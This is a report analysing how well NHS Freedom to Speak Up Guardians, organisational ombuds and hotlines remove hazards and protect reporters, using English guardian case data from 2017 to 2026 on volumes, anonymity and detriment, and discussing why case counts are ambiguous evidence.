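# Measuring Whether Speak-Up Guardians and Ombuds Offices Improve Safety and Protect Those Who Report

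## Speak-up intermediaries and what success would mean

A speak-up intermediary is a person or office, outside a worker's line of management, that receives concerns from staff and helps get a response. Hospitals, universities, corporations, government agencies and nuclear plants have them. A worker who notices something dangerous would normally tell a manager, but the manager may have caused the problem, already dismissed the concern, or be the person the worker fears. The intermediary gives that worker somewhere else to go. This report uses "reporter" for anyone who raises a concern, whether or not the law would call them a whistleblower.

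Employers and governments set up these offices because they expect them to make workplaces safer and protect people who speak up. It is hard to establish whether an office does either, and most of the numbers that offices publish are only indirect evidence.

### Guardians, ombuds offices and hotlines

In England the best-known intermediary is the Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, whom health organisations appoint for their own staff. More than 1,500 guardians work in the National Health Service (NHS), independent providers, hospices and national bodies, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). That office led and trained the guardians until it closed on 30 June 2026. Its *Annual Report April 2024* (2025) says guardians make sure that reporters are thanked, that someone responds to the issue, and that reporters hear about the response. The response has to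 come from other people, usually managers or senior clinicians. The job also varies a lot from place to place. *Turning data into intelligence*, a report by GSL, a company that supplies guardians, quotes a study whose researchers considered the title "an umbrella term" for several different roles.

Guardians must log every case. A case is one concern as the intermediary records it, so one event can produce several cases or none. The totals go to a national collection each quarter. NHS England, which oversees the health service, has taken over that collection and made employers, instead of guardians, responsible for submitting the figures, as it announced in *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*.

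An organisational ombuds works under much tighter limits and represents nobody. The International Ombuds Association's *What Do Organizational Ombuds Do* describes a senior person whom the employer designates as an independent neutral and who reports to the highest possible level. The American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026) contains the fullest recent statement of the limits, in a model law for US states to adopt. Under the model law, an ombuds may talk a problem through with anyone in the organisation, help people communicate, refer them elsewhere, and warn leaders about emerging or systemic concerns. An ombuds may not conduct formal investigations, decide disputes, make policy or take part in disciplinary proceedings.

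An ombuds also may not receive notice. In law, an organisation has notice of a complaint once it reaches someone with authority to accept it, and from then on the organisation may have to act. Telling the ombuds does not have this effect. *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (Ombuds Blog, 2026) reports that the profession is making this point more explicit in its standards, whose final draft was open for members' comments until July 2026. Howard (2022), in *What Is an Organizational Ombuds*, explains that these limits exist because the office complements the formal channels by helping people who will not use them or are afraid to. For the same reason, under the model law the office creates no permanent records containing confidential information and promptly destroys its working notes.

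Hotlines are among the more formal intermediaries. A hotline is a phone number or web form, often run by an outside contractor, that staff use to report suspected wrongdoing to their employer. The report goes to compliance, legal or personnel staff, who open a file and may investigate, and it puts the company on notice. Hotlines therefore produce data that auditors like, such as how many days a file stayed open and how often investigators found the allegation true. An ombuds office could not produce most of those figures without breaking its own rules.

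### Anonymous and confidential reports

A report is anonymous when the recipient does not know who made it, and confidential when the recipient knows but does not tell. People often use the two words interchangeably.

NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up data collection* explains to guardians the difference between confidential and anonymous reporters. A confidential reporter gives a name on the condition that the guardian will not pass it on without consent, unless the law requires it. An anonymous reporter is unwilling, or feels unable, to give the guardian a name. The case counts as anonymous even if the guardian guesses who the reporter is, or if the reporter later trusts the guardian enough to say. NHS England counts cases this way because the initial choice may indicate fear or hesitation, which it wants to track. The anonymity rate therefore records how people first approached the office,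 and it overstates by an unknown amount the share of reporters whom guardians never identified.

The difference matters for follow-up. A guardian who knows the reporter's name can ask another question, pass on the result, and check six months later how work is going. If the reporter is anonymous, the guardian can do this only if the reporter makes contact again or a system lets them exchange messages without names. Ombuds offices rely on confidentiality. The International Ombuds Association's *Navigating the Revised IOA Standards of Practice* treats the identity of everyone who seeks help, and everything they communicate, as confidential, and allows the ombuds to share trends only in a form that protects that confidentiality. The most important exception for safety is an imminent risk of serious harm.

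### Two aims that can come apart

People want a speak-up office to get hazards removed, for example by having a faulty machine replaced, a surgeon retrained or a false inspection record corrected. They also want reporters to come to no harm for speaking up. The English health service calls this harm detriment, and US sources call it retaliation. NHS England's examples are being ostracised, given unfavourable shifts, passed over for promotion or moved to another team. By its definition, detriment can be a failure to act as well as a deliberate act.

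Suppose a nurse reports that an infusion pump delivers the wrong dose, and the hospital withdraws the pump. Over the following months, her manager gives her the worst shifts and her colleagues stop talking to her. Her report removed the hazard, but she suffered for making it. When a reporter comes back months later to describe such treatment, NHS England has the guardian open a new case, count it in that quarter, and leave the original case unchanged. The national return contains only totals for each organisation, so its readers cannot connect the two cases.

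An office can also fail in the opposite way, protecting the person who reports but leaving the hazard in place, without any misconduct by its staff. Under the American Bar Association's model law, an ombuds takes specific action on a person's issue only with that person's express permission, unless the ombuds can act while protecting the person's identity or one of the exceptions applies. An engineer might be the only one who could have seen a colleague falsify a test, and might refuse permission because any approach to management would identify him. If the danger is not imminent, the ombuds follows the profession's standards by keeping quiet, which protects the engineer but leaves the false test result on file.

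NHS staff seem to distinguish between the two aims. In the 2025 NHS Staff Survey, 61.5% said they felt safe raising any concern, while 47.6% believed that their organisation would act on it. These expectations are poor evidence about guardians because they come from the whole workforce, most of whom have never met one. They do show that a sizeable group expects speaking up to be safe but have no effect.

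### From a hazard to a safer workplace

Several steps lead from a hazard to its removal, and each one can fail. Someone has to notice the hazard, decide to speak up and choose how to report it. Then the office has to record the concern, someone has to look into it, and someone with authority has to act. Finally, the reporter has to hear what happened and not be harmed for speaking up.

Process measures record what the office did, such as how many cases it took in or how many days it needed, while outcome measures record what changed, which here means hazards removed and reporters unharmed. The usual measures correspond to the links in this chain as follows.

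| Link in the chain | Usual measure | Process or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone notices a hazard | None in common use | None |
| That person decides to speak | Staff trust survey | Outcome, but only a change in belief |
| The person chooses a route | Anonymity rate | Process |
| The office records the concern | Case volume | Process |
| Someone looks into it | Time to close; share substantiated | Process |
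| Someone with authority acts | Concerns resolved | Outcome, if anyone checks that the hazard has gone |
| The office tells the reporter the result | Share of reporters who received feedback | Process |
| Nobody harms the reporter | Reported detriment | Outcome, as the reporter perceives it |

Some of these measures are further from outcomes than they appear. A concern is substantiated when an inquiry finds it wholly or partly true. That confirms the hazard existed, but the hazard can remain for years afterwards. Time to close is also a weak measure, because the quickest way to close a file is to dismiss it. The number of concerns resolved is the most valuable figure in the table if the office goes back to check the hazard, but it records only an opinion if the manager responsible for the hazard decides what counts as resolved.

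Reported detriment is an outcome measure, but it captures only some cases. Guardians record it whenever a reporter feels they have suffered for speaking up, without requiring proof, even if the person originally spoke to someone else. These criteria are broad, but the measure misses anyone who leaves quietly or decides after the first experience never to approach the guardian again. The National Guardian's Office itself warned that not everyone may report detriment.

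The intermediary controls only a small part of the chain. It can record a concern carefully and keep the reporter informed, and by being trustworthy it may influence who decides to speak. Others must investigate and fix the problem, and an ombuds is not allowed to conduct a formal investigation. If each of the six links from noticing to acting worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 53% of hazards would be fixed. An office could therefore do its own part perfectly while nearly half of all hazards remained.

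England's national data on guardian cases do not record whether concerns were resolved. The National Guardian's Office's *Universal Job Description* told guardians that their records offered a measure of the "use and effectiveness" of the guardian route. Yet the fields that NHS England now collects cover how many cases were raised anonymously, how many involved patient safety, worker safety, bullying or other poor behaviour, and how many indicated detriment. GSL adds that many cases never go up the hierarchy because they are settled, or meant to be settled, in a conversation with a line manager, and that no national data exist on how those cases end. GSL sells guardian services and has an interest in showing their work, but the list of fields is enough to confirm that these data are missing.

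### Why the wanted outcome is hard to see

When a hospital withdraws a faulty pump in time, no register records the overdose that a patient would otherwise have received. Counting the accidents that do happen works badly for serious accidents because they are rare. If accidents occur independently, a plant that would average one serious accident every ten years without an intermediary has a 37% chance of a decade with none. An intermediary that halved the risk would raise that chance to 61%. An accident-free decade or a single accident is therefore only weak evidence about whether the office works.

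Some reporting schemes avoid this difficulty. Martha's Rule, named after a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after staff failed to act on her parents' worries, lets families and staff in English hospitals call for an urgent second opinion on a patient. *More than 500 lives may have been saved by Martha's Rule* (Luck) reports NHS England figures from September 2024 to February 2026. There were 12,301 calls, of which 4,047 were about a patient getting worse. Of those, 1,786 required a change of treatment and 534 led to a potentially life-saving intervention, such as a transfer to a specialist ward. These outcomes can be measured because each call concerns one patient, a clinician reviews that patient quickly, and the notes show what the clinician then did. The title says "may" because some of the 534 interventions would have happened anyway, an hour or a day later, and the figures cannot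 separate them out.

Guardians seldom receive concerns of that kind. Only 17.0% of their cases between April and September 2025 involved patient safety or quality of care, and the most common theme was inappropriate attitudes and behaviours. A ward's culture does not stop being dangerous at a single moment that could be recorded on a chart.

Improvements are also hard to credit to an ombuds. Rowe (2010), in *Identifying and Communicating the Usefulness of Organizational Ombuds*, argued that no single scientifically sound method exists for measuring the cost-effectiveness of an ombuds. The ombuds makes no management decisions, so improvements happen through other people's actions, and the work is almost entirely off the record. Good ombuds also keep a low profile and let managers own the solution, and claiming credit might damage the relationships that made the solution possible. A benefit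 may take years to appear; Rowe imagined a badly needed policy arriving two or six years after the ombuds began pressing for it. She still thought offices could demonstrate their usefulness in many other ways, for instance by comparing which kinds of caller choose the ombuds over other routes, and for which issues.

Her argument has force, but it also suits a profession that would rather not be tested. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises the US government on agency procedure, took a firmer line. Its *The Use of Ombuds in Federal Agencies* (2016) advised every ombuds office to arrange periodic evaluation and to look for ways of documenting its value for agency leaders without breaching confidentiality. The evidence came from surveys, interviews and case studies, and ombuds themselves reported many of the achievements the report lists. For example, offices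 that dealt with their own agency's staff were more likely to report giving people a safe way to discuss unsafe or illegal behaviour. This testimony is useful for understanding what the offices do, but it does not show how many unsafe practices stopped.

Some concerns never reach any office. The share an intermediary picks up is the number of concerns it receives divided by the number staff hold, and nobody knows the second number. A survey can ask people whether they have kept a concern to themselves, but a worker too frightened to tell a confidential ombuds may not tell a questionnaire either. Without that number, a rise in cases may mean that trust is growing or that danger is. Rowe described how growing trust could look from the employer's side: people come to trust a new ombuds, who then receives many serious cases, such as bullying or harassment, that had never come to light before.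 The employer's costs and the number of known problems both rise that year, although the problems already existed.

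## Case counts: English NHS guardians, 2017 to 2026

English guardians have counted their cases since April 2017, and for nine years the National Guardian's Office published the totals. The annual figure rose more than fivefold, from 7,087 to 38,158, then levelled off in the last full year before the office closed. The office and the ministers who presented its reports treated the rise as good news. They may be right, but the count would also have risen if hospitals had become worse places to work, or if staff had given up on their managers and taken their complaints to a guardian instead.

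### How guardians produced the figures

Each quarter, guardians entered their organisation's totals in an online portal under a fixed set of categories, following the National Guardian's Office's *Portal User Guide* (2023). The office asked only for outline figures because it wanted to understand how employers were running the role, according to its *Your Questions Answered* (2024). Guardians could keep fuller records locally, for example on reporters' race or disability, but did not have to send them in.

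Guardians categorise cases by what the reporter believes. Under NHS England's current rules, a case counts towards patient safety if the person speaking up thinks care is at risk, even if nobody could confirm it without an investigation. Guardians also tick every category that fits. If a nurse says that bullying on her ward has led colleagues to skip checks on patients, her case adds one to the total, one to bullying and one to patient safety. The shares therefore add up to more than 100%, with the four subject categories totalling 117% in 2025/26.

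Until the end of 2023/24, guardians could correct the previous quarter's figures. The National Guardian's Office ended this from 2024/25 and instead gave guardians an extra week to submit. When one guardian asked what would happen if a colleague missed the deadline because of sick leave, the office replied that, as a small team, it could not guarantee exceptions. Some late returns may therefore be missing from the last two years of the series. The office has still made small corrections, such as revising its count for the second quarter of 2025/26 from 9,587 cases to 9,605.

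### Nine years of totals

The figures below come from the National Guardian's Office's *Freedom to Speak Up Case Data*. Each year runs from April to March.

| Year | All cases | Change on previous year | Patient-safety cases | Patient-safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 7,087 | | 2,266 | 32.0% |
| 2018/19 | 12,244 | +73% | 3,523 | 28.8% |
| 2019/20 | 16,199 | +32% | 3,732 | 23.0% |
| 2020/21 | 20,388 | +26% | 3,668 | 18.0% |
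| 2021/22 | 20,362 | 0% | 3,838 | 18.8% |
| 2022/23 | 25,209 | +24% | 4,893 | 19.4% |
| 2023/24 | 32,167 | +28% | 6,006 | 18.7% |
| 2024/25 | 38,158 | +19% | 6,796 | 17.8% |
| 2025/26 | 37,770 | −1% | 6,618 | 17.5% |

The office's published figures are inconsistent in places. The National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2023* (2025) gives 25,382 cases for 2022/23, while the later tables give 25,209. For 2019/20, the separate counts for NHS trusts and other organisations add up to 943 fewer cases than the national total. These discrepancies are negligible compared with the fivefold rise in cases, but they are important when explaining a change of 1%.

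Case counts for the first two years covered only NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services (National Guardian's Office, *Speaking up data*). Hospices, private providers and family doctors' practices joined later. The number of guardians rose from about 200 in 2017 to nearly 600 when the 2019/20 figures came out (Clinical Services Journal, *Record numbers of HCWs speak up about safety concerns*). It had passed 1,000 by July 2023 (National Guardian's Office, *Highest numbers of speaking up cases raised with Freedom to Speak Up*, 2023) and had reached 1,519 by March 2026.

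The number of organisations is harder to follow because the sources count it differently. The office counted 792 registered organisations in its 2024/25 report and 820 in March 2026. For the two years before 2024/25, GSL counted the organisations listed in the published case data and found a drop from over 1,000 to about 850, while recorded cases rose by 28%.

Wider coverage explains only a little of the growth. In 2024/25, organisations other than trusts accounted for 4,348 cases. Trusts alone recorded 33,810, still 4.8 times the 2017/18 total.

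| Year | Guardians in trusts | Cases in trusts | Cases per trust guardian | Guardians elsewhere | Cases per guardian elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | 413 | 29,204 | 71 | 785 | 3.8 |
| 2024/25 | 437 | 33,810 | 77 | 941 | 4.6 |
| 2025/26 | 417 | 33,609 | 81 | 1,102 | 3.8 |

Nearly all the guardians added since 2024 work outside trusts, where each handles about four cases a year. That figure may be low partly because some guardians don't submit their data. The National Guardian's Office reported that when a guardian in Greater Manchester surveyed family doctors' practices and similar providers, 57 replied, and only ten of their guardians sent the office any quarterly data.

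A headcount also doesn't show how many hours guardians have for the role. The National Guardian's Office noted that trusts were appointing more of them full-time. Hampshire Hospitals appointed its first full-time guardian in April 2024, and concerns then rose by 56%, according to a National Guardian's Office case study. The trust also rewrote its policy, recruited more volunteer champions and ran an awareness month, so the increase cannot be due to the new post alone. The number of cases evidently depends on how much effort an employer puts into encouraging staff to speak up.

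### Changes in the categories

The National Guardian's Office added two case categories while the total was rising. It added worker safety in 2021/22 in response to concerns raised during the pandemic, according to its *Annual speaking up data summary 2021/22* (2022). For cases received from 1 April 2022, it added inappropriate attitudes or behaviours that fall short of bullying or harassment.

The change in April 2022 immediately reduced the share of cases recorded as bullying or harassment, from 29.5% in the last quarter under the old categories to 23.1% in the next. Over the full year, the number of these cases fell by 15%, from 6,471 to 5,491, even though total cases rose by 24%. The new category took in 7,608 cases. Guardians had probably begun filing some incidents there that they would previously have called bullying, so the 15% fall does not by itself show that bullying declined.

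Cases recorded under worker safety rose from 2,757 in the category's first year, or 13.5% of the total, to 15,367, or 40.7%, in 2025/26. Total cases rose by 85% over the same four years. Conditions for staff may have deteriorated, but guardians may also have got used to recording cases under this category, which covers wellbeing as well as safety. NHS England gives stress at work as an example of what it includes.

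GSL suspects the second explanation. It filed 7% of its 2023/24 cases under worker safety and wellbeing, compared with 32% nationally, and concluded that guardians elsewhere were over-reporting the theme. This comparison is weaker than it looks because GSL's shares add up to 100%, which suggests it gave each case a single theme, whereas the national return counts a case under every theme that applies.

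Patient-safety cases have nearly tripled since 2017, from 2,266 to 6,618, but their share of all cases has fallen from 32.0% to 17.5% because other cases grew even faster, from 4,821 to 31,152. The new categories are unlikely to have caused this drop. Guardians can tick both worker safety and patient safety for the same case, and the share had already fallen to 18.0% by 2020/21, before either new category existed. More likely, staff began bringing guardians a wider range of workplace problems.

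### Why a rise is ambiguous

The National Guardian's Office described the 2024/25 figures as a story of growing trust and attributed the increase to guardians' work in breaking down barriers. GSL had objected to the same claim a year earlier, arguing that case numbers are too blunt to measure trust. The reason for the objection is clearer if the count is written as a product of five factors:

*cases = staff covered × concerns per person × chance of speaking × share who choose the guardian × share recorded*

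Concerns per person is the average number of concerns a worker has in a year. The chance of speaking is the share of those concerns that staff raise with anyone. Staff take some of the concerns they raise to the guardian and the rest to managers, unions, personnel departments or regulators. The guardian then logs some or all of the concerns received.

Between 2017/18 and 2024/25 the count grew 5.4 times. With the other four factors fixed, any one of these changes would have been enough:

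- Guardians came to cover 5.4 times as many staff. The figures for trusts rule this out as the main cause, since trusts did not come to employ five times as many people.
- The average worker came to have 5.4 times as many concerns. The pandemic and staff shortages may have pushed the number up, though hardly that far.
- Staff became 5.4 times as likely to speak. A share cannot exceed 100%, so they would have to have raised less than 19% of their concerns in 2017/18.
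- The guardian's share of the concerns that staff raised grew 5.4 times. The same ceiling applies, but a starting share below 19% is easy to believe for a role that had only just begun.
- Guardians logged 5.4 times as large a share of what they heard. That would mean they logged less than a fifth of it in the first year, unless they also began splitting single concerns into several cases.

The increase probably has several causes, and their effects multiply. If each of the five factors had risen by 40%, the count would be 5.4 times as large.

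There is some evidence on the last two factors. A study that GSL quotes found that some guardians "bat away" lesser concerns while others "count everything", despite having the same guidance, so the same conversation could add a case at one hospital but not at another. If guardians have become more thorough, some of the rise reflects better record-keeping.

GSL also asks people why they came to a guardian, which the national collection doesn't cover. In 49% of its cases, people had already tried someone else without success or expected nobody else to listen. This weakens the explanation that rising case counts reflect growing trust, since the number of such cases would also rise if managers became worse at listening.

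Comparing groups of staff raises the same difficulty. Doctors and dentists accounted for 6.1% of cases in 2023/24 but 10.5% of the NHS workforce, which the national office saw as a potential concern. GSL replied that nobody can conclude that without knowing what else doctors do with their concerns. They may be more afraid than nurses, or may take the matter to a senior colleague who can fix it.

### A worked example

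Suppose a hospital group's 10,000 staff have 500 concerns in a year, or 0.05 each. To begin with, assume that the guardian is the only route for raising concerns and records every one raised. If staff raise 20% of their concerns, the guardian logs 100 cases and 400 concerns go unheard, meaning that staff never raise them through any route.

The following year the guardian logs 200 cases. Staff may still have 500 concerns but now raise 40% of them, so the number unheard falls from 400 to 300. Or the hospital may have deteriorated, so that staff now have 1,000 concerns and still raise only 20% of them. The number unheard then doubles to 800.

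Now suppose that staff can also go to their managers. They have 500 concerns, take 100 to the guardian and 100 to managers, and keep 300 to themselves. Then they lose faith in the managers, or notice the guardian's posters, and take all 200 of the concerns they raise to the guardian. The guardian's count doubles, but the hospital still hears about only 200 concerns.

| What changed | Concerns held | Guardian's count | Unheard concerns |
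|---|---|---|---|
| Staff speak more readily | 500 both years | 100 → 200 | 400 → 300 |
| More goes wrong | 500 → 1,000 | 100 → 200 | 400 → 800 |
| Staff switch from managers to the guardian | 500 both years | 100 → 200 | 300 → 300 |

The guardian would send the same return in all three cases. In the first and the last, the hospital also ends the year with the same 200 concerns raised with the guardian and 300 unheard, although only in the first has anything improved. Taking concerns to the guardian instead of a manager could do harm, because a manager who would have fixed a broken hoist the same afternoon may now hear about it from the guardian a week later. It could also do good if the managers had been ignoring the hoist for a year.

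### Do more reports mean safer care?

Many people who work on safety regard a high number of reports as a healthy sign. They argue that mistakes happen everywhere but people report them only in open workplaces.

The best-known evidence for this is *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996), which studied medication errors in eight units of two American hospitals. Nurses answered a survey about their unit's leadership and teamwork, and over six months investigators collected errors by reviewing patients' charts and asking staff. Detected error rates differed about tenfold between units, and units whose nurses thought well of their manager tended to have higher rates, the opposite of what Edmondson expected. An observer who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then visited the units and found that staff talked freely about mistakes in some and hid them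 in others. The more open units generally had higher detected error rates. Edmondson concluded that the well-led teams were probably catching and admitting more errors rather than making more.

The study covered only eight units, and its error count depended partly on what nurses would tell the investigators, so the true rate in each unit remained unknown. The study makes it credible that a high count can come from openness, but it provides no way to tell whether openness explains the high count at a particular hospital.

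*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell et al., 2015) examined reports from 148 English hospital trusts in the National Reporting and Learning System, a national database of patient-safety incidents. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone. The system was spreading through the health service during those years, so the increase does not mean that hospitals became sixteen times as dangerous.

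Trusts' incident reporting rates over one year had no significant association with mortality or patient satisfaction. Trusts that faced more litigation claims per bed reported fewer incidents. Reporting was higher where staff said their employer kept reports confidential and gave feedback, although the correlations were weak, all below 0.3.

This gives little support for ranking hospitals by their number of reports, whether a high number is taken as a good sign or a bad one. But one year of data can miss a real relationship, and mortality depends on many things besides safety, above all how ill the patients are. Incident reports also differ from guardian cases, since staff file incident reports as a routine part of the job, while many go to a guardian because routine channels have not worked for them.

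Some evidence links high guardian case counts to worse organisations. GSL found that clients the Care Quality Commission, England's health inspectorate, rated as requiring improvement averaged 170 cases, while those rated good averaged 97. The national data had a smaller gap in the same direction. Among the English trusts that GSL serves, those where staff felt more strongly that they had a voice averaged 102 cases, while the others averaged 166.

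These are raw averages, not rates per employee. GSL's clients with more than 5,000 staff had nearly three times as many cases as its smaller ones, so part of the difference may be due to size. GSL left open whether staff in well-run organisations have fewer concerns or raise them elsewhere.

This problem has a longer history in aviation. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports of hazards and near misses. NASA cautions that the reports are not a random sample, because people choose whether to report. The several thousand reports it receives each year about aircraft straying from their assigned altitude might cover most such events or a small fraction of them. One region may appear to have more near collisions than another only because its pilots know the system better. NASA says the number of reports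 shows the minimum number of times something happened, and that the real value of the data is in the written narratives.

A guardian's count does not establish even that minimum. Several people may report the same event, each adding a case, and a case counts towards patient safety if the reporter believes it does. The 6,618 patient-safety cases of 2025/26 could therefore reflect fewer than 6,618 hazards. The narratives might help here too, but most stay in guardians' local records.

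### The flat year, 2025/26

After three years of growth between 19% and 28%, the count fell by 388 cases, or 1%, in 2025/26. That year the government announced that the national office would close, following the Dash Review of patient-safety bodies. The quarterly figures fit poorly with the idea that this caused the fall. Cases were already 3.9% below the previous year's level in April to June, before the review came out on 7 July 2025, a date given in the *FTSU Annual Report 2025* (2025) from NHSBT, the national blood and transplant service. They were 3.4% above it from July to September, level with it in the autumn, and 3.9% below it again from January to March. However, uncertainty about the office's future had started before the review, and its board had agreed in January 2025 to cut back its work.

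The National Guardian's Office took the earlier rise in cases as a sign of growing trust. When only the first half of the year was available, it took the flat figure as a sign of "continued willingness" to raise concerns. GSL would welcome a fall, since it hopes that ordinary conversations with managers will eventually leave guardians with less to do. Because people can read a rise, a flat figure or a fall as success, the case count is a poor test of whether the guardians are succeeding.

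The count may have stayed level for several reasons. It may just have been a pause, like the one in 2021/22, after which cases rose by 24% in a year. Guardians may have been short of time, as trusts had 20 fewer of them than a year before and each handled more cases than in either of the previous two years. Some returns may also be missing, since cases from outside the trusts fell by 4% even though the number of registered organisations rose.

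A more worrying possibility is that staff had more concerns but were less willing to raise them, so the two changes cancelled out. If concerns in the hospital group of 10,000 rose from 500 to 625 while the chance of speaking up fell from 40% to 32%, the guardian would log 200 cases in both years, but unheard concerns would rise from 300 to 425. Staff confidence in speaking up fell to a five-year low in the 2025 NHS Staff Survey, which gives this explanation some support.

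The office also introduced a new records system in April 2025, which it said made the data more consistent. The new system may have changed what guardians logged. Operational ambulance staff were listed as a separate group in 2024/25, with 401 cases, but have no figure in the 2025/26 table. Cases from "other" staff rose from 1,272 to 1,763 between those years.

Much of the data needed to distinguish between these explanations is not hard to collect. Staff numbers for each organisation would turn the count into a rate, and a list of organisations that sent nothing would identify missing returns. Guardians' paid hours would show whether the count stops growing when their time runs out. Researchers could test how consistently guardians record cases by giving a sample of them the same twenty written scenarios and comparing how many cases each would log.

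Switching between routes is harder to detect. Employers would need to count the concerns that reach managers, personnel departments and incident systems in the same period, and guardians would need to ask each reporter whom they had told first. Staff could report in an anonymous survey whether they had a concern in the past year, whether they raised it, and with whom. Their answers would give rough estimates of concerns per person and of the chance that someone with a concern raises it. An independent check on a few hazards, such as Edmondson's chart reviews, would help show whether more was going wrong.

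NHS England has started on the first of these. Its new form fills in each organisation's size automatically, which should allow cases to be related to the size of the workforce. But under the guide to the collection that NHS England issued on 23 July 2026, the data will not be published centrally, and the collection's owners will decide what to release and where. Unless they release the data, the public series will end with the 37,770 cases of 2025/26.

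## Anonymity, detriment and willingness to speak up again

A guardian's case total shows how many concerns staff raised, but not what happened to those staff afterwards. The National Guardian's Office therefore also collected the number of cases people raised anonymously, the number involving someone who felt they had suffered for speaking up, and the number of reporters who would speak up again. Guardians sent all three figures with their quarterly returns. The table gives the anonymity and detriment series.

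| Year | Anonymous cases | Share of all cases | Detriment cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 1,254 | 17.7% | 361 | 5.1% |
| 2018/19 | 1,491 | 12.2% | 564 | 4.6% |
| 2019/20 | 2,037 | 12.6% | 544 | 3.4% |
| 2020/21 | 2,379 | 11.7% | 632 | 3.1% |
| 2021/22 | 2,120 | 10.4% | 856 | 4.2% |
| 2022/23 | 2,366 | 9.4% | 997 | 4.0% |
| 2023/24 | 3,046 | 9.5% | 1,285 | 4.0% |
| 2024/25 | 4,413 | 11.6% | 1,106 | 2.9% |
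| 2025/26 | 4,665 | 12.4% | 1,104 | 2.9% |

### Anonymous cases

The share of cases in which reporters first approached the guardian anonymously fell from 17.7% to 9.4% over five years, which the National Guardian's Office took as a sign of "growing confidence in the guardian route". It had been more pessimistic about 2020/21, writing that anonymous reports "may be an indicator of fear and mistrust in the system". Protect, which advises British whistleblowers, quoted that remark with approval in *National Guardian data shows record number of health workers are speaking up*.

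The number of anonymous cases rose by 45% in 2024/25, which should be bad news on either reading, but the office still described the year as one of growing trust.

The share of cases raised anonymously can change for reasons unrelated to trust. Between 2017/18 and 2022/23, the number of anonymous cases nearly doubled, and their share fell only because named cases grew almost fourfold, from 5,833 to 22,843. Some of that growth probably came from people who had never been afraid to give their names. Staff were bringing guardians a wider range of workplace problems, and someone complaining about a rude colleague has less reason to stay anonymous than someone accusing a surgeon.

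A rise in the anonymous share is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital's guardian receives 100 cases a year, ten of them anonymous. If staff become more afraid, 15 people who would have given their names may withhold them, and the anonymous share goes from 10% to 25%. But the hospital might instead open a web form that accepts reports without names, and 15 people who would otherwise have kept quiet might use it. Then 25 of 115 cases would be anonymous, or 22%. The two shares are similar, but only in the second case does the guardian hear 15 more concerns. People might also use the form because it is quicker than finding the guardian.

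The number of named cases helps to separate these explanations. It drops from 90 to 75 in the hospital where staff are frightened, and stays at 90 in the hospital with the web form. Nationally, named cases rose by 4,624 (16%) in 2024/25, while anonymous cases rose by 1,367. That looks more like new people coming forward than existing users withholding their names. In 2025/26, anonymous cases rose by 252 but named cases fell by 640, so the total fell slightly. This combination is more worrying, though the numbers are small and some people may have stopped coming for reasons other than fear.

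The return may also understate anonymity. The National Guardian's Office did not require guardians to fill in the box for anonymous cases. When an organisation left it empty, the office still included that organisation's cases in the total it used to calculate the anonymous share.

A larger gap is that the national return has no box for confidential cases, in which reporters trust the guardian, but not their employer, with their name. The guardians whom GSL supplies escalated 44% of their cases in 2023/24, and in 46% of those the reporter asked the guardian to keep their details confidential. Together, these figures imply that about 20% of all GSL's cases were escalated without the reporter's name, while 8.0% were anonymous. If more reporters began asking guardians to hide their names from managers, the national figures would not change.

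### Detriment

Guardians record detriment on the reporter's word. NHS England tells them to go by what the person describes, even if the person doesn't call it "detriment", since many people will never have heard the official term. Ill-treatment unconnected to a report, such as discrimination for other reasons, does not count.

One guardian asked the National Guardian's Office whether the detriment category covered fear of harm or actual harm. The office replied that fear, anticipation and risk do not count, and that it uses the word "indicated" rather than "actual" so that nobody thinks a case needs proof from an investigation or an employment tribunal.

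Relying on perceived detriment produces errors in both directions. A nurse who gets three weekend shifts in a row after speaking up may blame her report, although the rota would have given her those shifts anyway. A doctor whose promotion panel had heard about his report may never learn why he was turned down. The quarterly return would include the nurse's case and omit the doctor's.

A bigger problem is timing, because harm comes after the report, often long after. A midwife might speak to a guardian in May, her manager might work out in July who had complained, and by autumn her colleagues might be avoiding her. If she goes back to the guardian in January, NHS England's rules count that as a new case in that quarter, even if her first is still open. In a report to its board on April to September 2024, University Hospitals Sussex (2026) noted that some staff had mentioned detriment from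 having spoken up in the past. Some people in a quarter's detriment cases therefore spoke up in earlier quarters, and others had spoken up to a manager instead of the guardian.

The published rate divides detriment cases by all cases received in the same period, including those from people whose managers have not yet heard that they spoke up. This understates the risk of detriment while the total is growing. For example, suppose one reporter in ten suffers harm, always in the year after reporting. A guardian who receives 100 cases in the first year and 200 in the second will log ten detriment cases in the second year, a rate of 5%. If the total stays at 200, the guardian will log 20 in the third year and the rate will double to 10%, although managers have treated reporters no worse.

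The national total of cases grew by 73% in 2018/19, so that year's detriment cases were 4.6% of the year's total but 8.0% of the previous year's. The recent fall remains when detriment cases are compared with the previous year's total to allow for a delay before harm is reported. On that measure, they went from 5.1% in 2023/24 to 2.9% in 2025/26, a steeper drop than the one the office published. The one-year lag is only a guess, however, because nobody has recorded how long harm usually takes to appear or to reach a guardian.

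Employers may have started treating reporters better, but guardians may also have changed what they logged. Most of the fall came in 2024/25, when detriment cases dropped by 14% while all cases rose by 19%. The National Guardian's Office's *Updated recording cases and reporting data guidance* (2024) took effect on 1 April that year, and the office gave its answer about fear in a webinar on that guidance. If some guardians had been counting people who only feared harm, they would then have stopped. However, the share of cases involving detriment fell gradually, from 3.9% in the last quarter under the old guidance to 3.4%, 3.2%, 2.9% and 2.2%, and it was back at 3.1% a year later. Guardians may have been slow to adopt the new rule, but that would not explain the recovery.

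Anonymity may also have played a part. Anonymous cases rose by 45% in the year that detriment fell, and some reporters may have avoided harm because a manager cannot easily punish someone whose name nobody knows. Others may have suffered harm after colleagues guessed who they were, but not gone back to tell a guardian because they did not want to identify themselves.

Figures for a single year can also show detriment either rising or falling. Protect announced that more health workers were facing detriment in 2020/21, because the share had risen from 2.7% in the first quarter to 3.5% in the last. Over the full year the share was 3.1%, down from 3.4% the year before, although the number of cases rose from 544 to 632.

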